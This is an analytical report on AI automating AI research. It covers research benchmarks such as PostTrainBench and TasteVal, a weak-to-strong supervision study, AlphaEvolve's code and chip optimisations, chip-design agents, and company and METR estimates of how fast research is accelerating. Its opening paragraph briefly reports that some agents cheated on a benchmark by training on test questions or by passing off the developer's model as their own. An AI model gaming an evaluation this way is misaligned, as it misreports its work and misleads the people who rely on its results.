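PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can raise a small base model's score on a particular test, such as school mathematics or medical advice, in ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. In results from early 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23% across four base models and seven tests. The developers' own trained versions of these models averaged 51%. The comparison favours the developers, who had far more time and compute, although they were training for general use and not for one test at a time. On a test of calling software functions correctly,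 one agent raised a Google model's score to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting the developer's finished model as their own work.

A PostTrainBench score reflects both the choice of experiments and the skill to carry them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having an AI system choose experiments and interpret the results while a fixed coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight research tasks included choosing training data and training a small language model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent.

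Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time people and models needed to reach a given score. If the best human attempt took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 per attempt, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for a person. Model efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

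The best final score, with no credit for speed, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The two rates can differ so much because extra computing time brings less and less improvement. Suppose the expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model whose scores are 5% higher at every point reaches about 1.00 after 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient even though its results are only 5% better. A factor of 2.3 is valuable to a company that is short of chips for experiments, but it doesn't mean the model's discoveries are 2.3 times as good.

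TasteVal is also relevant to how much hardware AI research needs, because a model that can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best predictions are now about halfway between a simple guess (that the score will equal the previous one) and the limit set by chance variation. Forcing Claude Opus 5 to think at length between experiments made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but raised total cost by 53%. The interval around the efficiency estimate includes no gain. Computing power spent on thinking may therefore replace some of what experiments use, but how much is unclear.

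The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A separate program labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no structurally new component in any of them. It found none in the human submissions either, so the tasks may not have required one.

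Anthropic's study of April 2026 gave agents more freedom. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which matters if people one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The score is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers when it learns from the weak model instead:

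share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed every hypothesis and designed every experiment. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

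The agents had far more working hours than the two people, so the result is better evidence of what a company can now buy for $18,000 than of whether agents or people are better researchers. Anthropic also says the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. A search with a clear score can find methods that suit the particular models and data it uses, as happened with some speedrun records. The agents probably found something real about their small models, but the research was meant for supervising large ones.

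### Why the results disagree

By late 2026, AI systems scored nearly perfectly on SWE-bench, could do about a week's work in METR's tests and chose experiments more efficiently than experts. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

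The most important difference is how clearly a task defines success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks, so the models had to work out what a good result would be. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, and Opus 4.5's by slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both are consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. The human experts didn't attempt the harder version, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen as much.

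Familiarity with the code matters too. METR compares an AI system with a professional who has never seen the project, but its 2025 trial compared AI-assisted work with the work of people who had known the project for years. An agent can read a million lines of code quickly, but it lacks the knowledge that the developers never wrote down.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on METR's scale with the lengths of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a ten-hour horizon corresponds to a real task of about 18 minutes. Naam did not measure the horizons but estimated them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so the exact ratios mean little. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat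 a time horizon as the amount of work a company can hand over to AI.

The cost of checking helps explain how a capable system can slow people down. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours by hand. With an agent, it takes 10 minutes to write the instructions and some time to review the result, and if the result is no good, the developer does the whole task by hand. The average time then depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long the review takes:

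| Success rate | With 45 minutes of review | With 5 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 145 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 50% | 115 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 80% | 79 minutes | 39 minutes |

These figures are invented, but they resemble the situation in early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have accepted only about half of those patches, the useful success rate was 20% to 26%. With 45 minutes of review, an agent has to succeed at least 46% of the time to save any work. Better models succeed more often, while automatic tests and machine-checked proofs shorten the review, so the same agent can be far more useful on a program with good tests.

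All of these tests also give the AI system its goal. In the weak-to-strong study, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and TasteVal deliberately leaves out the choice of problem. METR's November update includes a task closer to choosing a problem, in which models design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

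This kind of judgment is hard to test, and hard to train, because it is slow to check. A computer can run a patch against a thousand tests in minutes, but METR's own researchers had to read each proposed evaluation, and it may take years to learn whether a research problem was worth choosing.

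## Programs written by AI that save computing power or help design chips

Speeding up code is a natural task for AI systems, because a computer can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster. Faster code also gets more work out of the same chip, which links automatic programming directly to hardware. Google has run AI-written code of this kind across its data centres since about 2024, and AI systems now also help engineers design chips.

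### AlphaEvolve and Google's job scheduler

The best-documented system is AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary search system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch, its forerunner at Google DeepMind, could evolve only one Python function of up to 20 lines, and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any language, and thousands of samples are enough. A larger model made no difference to FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve works better with better models. Its loop goes like this:

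1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. One of Google's Gemini models proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad candidates fail before the expensive ones.
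5. The program and its scores go into the database, and the loop starts again. The database favours high scores but also keeps some variety, because a mediocre program may contain a useful idea.

One of its first uses was in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of free memory, or the reverse, and the leftover resource then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg was already using to rank machines, and found this one:

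score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg uses the score, along with other considerations, to choose a machine, and higher scores are better. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 2 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so c is 1, m is 0.125 and the score is −9.25. A therefore ranks higher. On B, the job would have taken the last free core and left 56 gigabytes of memory with no free core to use it.

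The evaluator was a simulator that used past records of jobs and machines. Google then tested the rule on recent data that the search had not used, and deployed it everywhere. Later measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Trying machine-written code was also safe here because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity but wouldn't break anything.

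### Savings in training and in chip circuits

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into pieces. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days. Such tuning used to take months of engineering according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the same work, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

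AlphaEvolve edited a second kernel, which runs the attention step of a transformer. A compiler had already optimised the code, but AlphaEvolve made it 32% faster for one important model. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs.

The first result in chip design was weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). But the ordinary software that turns circuit descriptions into hardware independently found the same unnecessary bits, so the change probably saved little or nothing in the finished chip.

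These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small compared with the usual pace of progress. Recovering 0.7% of the computers and cutting training time by 1% together raise effective compute by about 1.7%. If software efficiency triples every year, it improves by that much in less than six days.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and reports that an efficient but counterintuitive circuit it designed went into the silicon. The post doesn't give the area or power that the circuit saves. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced write amplification (the amount of data written to storage for each byte the user asked to write)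 by 20%.

### Failures, typical gains and headroom

Google chose which of these results to publish, and a list of successes is weak evidence about the average attempt. In a hypothetical test of AlphaEvolve on 100 programs, 60 don't improve, 30 become 2% faster and 10 become 25% faster. The average gain is 3.1%, but anyone who reads only about the best ten will think it is 25%.

The customer stories in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) have the same problem. Google selected them to sell the product, though the results may be accurate. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error in its sales forecasts by just over 5% in 200 iterations.

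Novikov and colleagues give something like a failure rate only for mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time, beat it about 20% of the time, and fell short about 5% of the time. This rate is hard to apply elsewhere because the team selected the problems, many of them on the advice of mathematicians, and many of the matched answers were probably already the best possible.

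The published figures also leave out much of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A two-day search may therefore depend on an evaluator that took much longer to get right.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some independent evidence that the method works. It presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

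A successful search also doesn't show how much improvement is left. A kernel can't do arithmetic faster than its chip allows, so if it runs at 60% of the chip's maximum speed, no rewrite that does the same arithmetic can make it more than 1.67 times as fast. After a 23% speed-up it runs at 74%, and further rewrites can make it at most 1.36 times as fast. Going beyond that limit requires an algorithm that does less arithmetic, and such algorithms are hard to find. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

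### Anthropic's training-speed test and Amdahl's law

Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups from a test it repeats with every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

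If the original code takes 52 minutes to run, the Opus 4 version takes about 17 minutes, the researcher's takes 13 and the Mythos Preview version takes one. These results are strong evidence that the models improved, because the task stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about the limits of human skill, since a researcher with several weeks might make the code well over 4 times faster.

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real-world training, because the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Companies have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains their largest models.

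As with the compilers Brooks discussed, speeding up one part of the work can save at most that part's share of the time. Amdahl's law gives the exact amount. If a step takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a training run of 100 hours in which one step accounts for 20 hours. Making that step 50 times faster reduces it to 24 minutes, but the other 80 hours don't change. The run now takes 80.4 hours, so it is only 1.24 times as fast. The table gives the time saved for steps of different sizes:

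| Step's share of the running time | Step made 2 times faster | Step made 50 times faster | Step removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 19.6% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 78.4% | 80% |

Doubling the speed of a step achieves half of the saving possible from speeding it up. In Google's case, a 23% speed-up shortened the kernel's running time by about 19%. Since this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, the kernel must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time.

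The law also explains why the same fix can greatly speed up a small program but barely speed up a large one. Loading data might take 90% of the time in a carelessly written script but 2% in a professional training run. Loading it 50 times faster would make the script 8.5 times as fast but shorten the professional run by less than 2%.

### Google's chip-layout method and the dispute over it

AI can also add compute by helping to design better chips. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* for deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, which are mostly memory. The positions of the blocks affect wire length, and so the chip's speed and power use. A reinforcement learning system places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The team reported that in under six hours the system produced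 layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months. Google has used the method, later named AlphaChip, in several generations of TPUs.

Other chip designers doubted that Google's layout method was better than existing software. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as well as it could from what Google had released. It found that older methods often did better, including simulated annealing, which moves blocks at random and gradually accepts fewer of the moves that make the layout worse. Google replied that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the system first trains on other layouts, and had used far less compute. Critics answered that Google had not released the data needed for a fair replication. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024.

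Google's continued use of AlphaChip is reasonable evidence that it works on Google's chips, but doesn't show whether the best conventional software would do as well with the same computing power. The TPU designs that would make the best test are confidential. Investors seem convinced anyway. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that Ricursive, a start-up founded by the AlphaChip team, reached a valuation of $4 billion.

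### Agents that design chips

Placing blocks is one step in designing a chip, and newer systems attempt much more of the process. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that the three main makers of design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell AI agents. The companies mean different things by "autonomous", and older tools still check the work of all the agents.

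In benchmarks, agents often fail at chip design. Wong (2026), in *IC-Atlas*, had six agents take 24 digital and 9 analog circuits from a specification to a physical layout. Only 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones passed all the checks, or about 110 of the 396 runs. The agents had trouble with interactions between stages of the design, such as a change to the logic that causes a timing problem in the layout. They also lost good versions they had found and failed to repair faults they had diagnosed. The successful runs often improved substantially on the baseline designs.

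On a harder benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent used Claude Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents, which sells chip-design automation, made the test difficult on purpose, so the score does not show how often agents fail on ordinary design work.

The most ambitious claim so far is for Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture that a start-up says AI agents designed from scratch. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) gives its performance per watt as 4.59 times that of an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and comparing it with a faster type of processor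 would be a harder test.

OpenAI has working samples of Jalapeño, its chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time for such a chip at two to three years. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from when hiring for the team began, so part of the difference comes from the choice of starting date.

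It is also hard to say how much AI sped up the design. OpenAI credits its models with accelerating parts of it, but the company also had plenty of money and an experienced partner in Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* found it unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively. The most specific figures, which OpenAI gave to Shan and colleagues, are that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix unit by 10% and that of another arithmetic unit by 8%.

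AI also writes software for the chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code ran selected parts of one model 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. OpenAI points out that these figures don't apply to the whole model, as expected from Amdahl's law.

### Days for software, years for chips

A better kernel can go into the next training run, but a better chip design has to wait for factories and data centres. Jalapeño's schedule, mostly from Shan and colleagues, is fast by the industry's standards:

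| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI starts to hire the team | mid-2024 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Published tests of samples | August 2026 |
| First use in data centres (planned) | end of 2026 |
| Most of the production (planned) | end of 2027 |

Amdahl's law applies to this schedule too. If AI cuts design time from 24 months to nine, and going from tape-out to high-volume production takes another 25, the total falls from 49 months to 34, a saving of 31%. Even if design were instant, those 25 months would remain. If software efficiency triples every year, it improves about tenfold in that time.

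Jalapeño's software improved faster than its hardware. Shan and colleagues found that software changes more than doubled the chip's output in some settings in under two weeks. A revised chip should deliver about 25% more performance per watt, but OpenAI had to go back to the factory to make it. The software won't keep improving as quickly as it did in those two weeks, because programmers had only just begun to work with the chip and the easiest gains come first.

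Companies release new chips more often by working on several generations at once, and OpenAI's second chip is already well advanced. But this doesn't make any single chip arrive sooner. A chip whose design starts in December 2026 and follows the same schedule, with nine months of design and another 25 to reach high volume, would add substantial computing power only around October 2029.

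## What AI companies report about machine-written code and research

New chip designs take years to add computing power, so if AI is already speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first at the companies that build the leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on this in 2026. Some are counts of code, some measure how much work agents finish without help, and a few measure the pace of progress. Figures that measure progress more directly tend to be smaller.

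### Code and output

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company considers the 80% figure an undercount, because its records miss some of Claude's code and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

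The share of code that a machine writes is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes, because programmers still have to decide what to build and find out whether it works. By the standards of the early 1950s, a compiler writes 100% of a modern program, since programmers no longer write the machine instructions themselves.

Output per person is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity, not quality. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have one less reason to inflate the total, but an agent may write long-winded code anyway. Elsewhere, the code-hosting site GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by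 mid-2026, about 14 times the earlier rate, though the output of useful software has surely grown by less.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Restricting the estimate to those projects makes the poll better than a count of code, since it excludes work that people took on only because it had become easy. But because the comparison is with having no AI, the figure includes any gains from earlier models.

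People are bad at this kind of estimate. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would become about 2.7. Anthropic expects the true figure for March was somewhat lower than 4, though it finds large gains plausible.

An earlier survey at Anthropic had more basic faults. The company cited it in a February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

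### How much supervision agents still need

If agents mostly carry out detailed instructions, how much they can speed up research is limited by how quickly people can give those instructions. Anthropic has reported that the share of research work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figure depends on what the company counts as a piece of work and as high-level supervision. The share would also rise if people gave agents many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

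Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes a job without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. But another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeed, and the mix of tasks changes as people learn what the agent can do.

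OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Until June, the agents' combined running time had been less than the time people worked.

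Running time measures effort rather than results, since an agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. OpenAI also used an automatic classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers had asked for. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly the harder and vaguer ones, the true success rate is lower than reported.

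Perhaps the most convincing of OpenAI's indicators, though a minor one, is that fewer researchers now ask for technical help in one of the company's main internal channels. Several teams that hold office hours for troubleshooting have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is better evidence than an opinion poll that agents solve real problems, because researchers don't stop asking colleagues for help in order to make a product look good. But it concerns only troubleshooting, and high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

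Google DeepMind describes a similar division of labour. AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The remaining 12% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because the first is a share of code changes and the second is a share of research work.

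### The 129 research decisions

People still choose most of the directions, so it matters how well models would choose. Anthropic tested this on records of its researchers' own sessions with Claude from early 2026:

1. Find a moment when a researcher took a detour, pursuing a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic found 129.
2. Show a model only the work up to that moment, and ask what it would do next.
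3. Give both suggestions to another copy of Claude, which can see how the session turned out, and ask which is better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, a club chess player shown only a grandmaster's mistakes would find a better move in many of those positions, but would still lose nearly every game against the grandmaster.

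The result depends on which moments are selected. When Anthropic tested 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half of all decisions were like the weak ones and half like the strong ones, a model that scored 64% on the weak ones and 20% on the strong ones would win 42% of the time. It would win half the time only if about 68% of decisions were weak. Nobody knows the true mix, and neither set includes the ordinary decisions in between.

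The judging is also uneven, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice turned out but had to imagine how the model's would have. This counts against the researcher when the researcher's choice went badly and against the model when that choice went well. The researcher may also have known things that were not in the session record.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone, because both figures come from the same 129 moments and have the same bias. The gain is about 17 decisions, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. Anthropic calls it an early signal, which seems about right.

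Anthropic also argues that judgment may matter less than people think. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. But Gundlach and colleagues traced 91% of the doublings in efficiency they measured to just two ideas. Both can be true, because those ideas produced their gains only after years of engineering at increasing scale. An AI that does the engineering would then speed up the use of good ideas long before it could replace the people who come up with them.

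### Whether progress itself has sped up

Outsiders have examined this question closely only once, when METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or the company's internal systems.

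METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers chance variation within one method of analysis. With other reasonable methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and the low end is hardly an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Taking all this into account, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

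The result depends a lot on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate as before, but that reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

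METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. If Anthropic's old rate of progress is 1, its current rate is 1.9. On a simple reading, AI adds about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. Tadepalli's objection, which brings AI's share below half, is about a different use of chips, the experiments that researchers run before the final training.

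EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the late-2025 speed-up. One possible factor is large-scale reinforcement learning, which had given OpenAI's models a similar boost a year earlier.

Readers can't check METR's reasons, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is believable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who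 read it might reach a different view. The assessment is stronger evidence than a company's own claims, though weaker than a study that others can repeat.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name. According to Decrypt, DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

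AI writes most of the code at both companies, but Anthropic appears to be progressing twice as fast as before, while the other company reports no significant change. The share of machine-written code is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic's agents may work with less supervision, or its researchers may have been shorter of labour to begin with. The two companies' indices may also differ too much to compare, and the other company could have sped up slightly even though its index held steady.

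A month later, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The interview is reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the explanation given in October for the above-trend score. He may have meant that AI contributes to many parts of the work, which the safety report also accepts, or the situation may have changed since DeepMind collected its data. The safety report deserves more weight for now because it relies on an index that the company had tracked over time.

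In September, OpenAI said that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of code and experiments. It published no estimate of its overall pace. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

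Suppose an improvement to a model takes 20 working days from idea to result, and an agent then makes the coding 8 times faster. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Before agents | Coding 8 times faster | Twice as much to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the change | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Writing the code | 6 days | 0.75 days | 0.75 days |
| Reviewing the code | 3 days | 3 days | 6 days |
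| Running experiments and waiting for chips | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total | 20 days | 14.75 days | 17.75 days |

The faster coding makes the whole process 1.36 times as fast as before. If the agent also produces more code than a person would, and reviewing takes twice as long, the process is only 1.13 times as fast as before.

Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company also tested the reviewer on old changes, including those with bugs that experienced engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website. The reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs.

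Some of the extra code is also worth little, because people usually do their most valuable work first. If a programmer has eight possible jobs worth 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and used to have time only for the first, doing all eight produces about 8 times as much code but only 2.9 times the value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

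Experiments need chips as well as code. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for the whole increase. An interruption that month suggests that chips are scarce. OpenAI had restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments, and in the following week their chip use in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%, so the researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

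Anthropic likewise says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had plenty of compute but few ideas, whereas a large company with thousands of agents may have plenty of ideas and too little compute.

One can put rough numbers on the whole chain. In the formula that Tadepalli borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress grows with the 0.55 power of labour. A fourfold gain in researchers' output therefore gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the software progress, if the chips for experiments stay the same. Software is also only part of progress. If software efficiency had been tripling every year while training compute grew 2.5-fold, speeding up the software part alone by 2.1 times would speed up the growth of effective compute by 1.6 times:

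| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI or before it |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 |
| Output, as staff estimate it | 4 |
| Software progress, calculated | 2.1 |
| Growth in effective compute, calculated | 1.6 |

So the amount of code can rise eightfold while the pace of progress less than doubles. The last two rows depend on the formula, which assumes that labour can always replace compute to some extent. If researchers have to wait for their experiments, the gains are smaller.

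The calculation also works in reverse. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled and asks how much AI must be helping its researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, she uses 2 to 3.
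2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the pace. She settles on about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

Cotra uses "tenfold labour" to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done per day, which is worth more than a team ten times as large. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain from the latest internal models at about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it is weaker support than it seems, because the 12 is another self-report and the 10 would be much lower if progress had sped up by 1.4 times or if AI were responsible for less than half of the speed-up.

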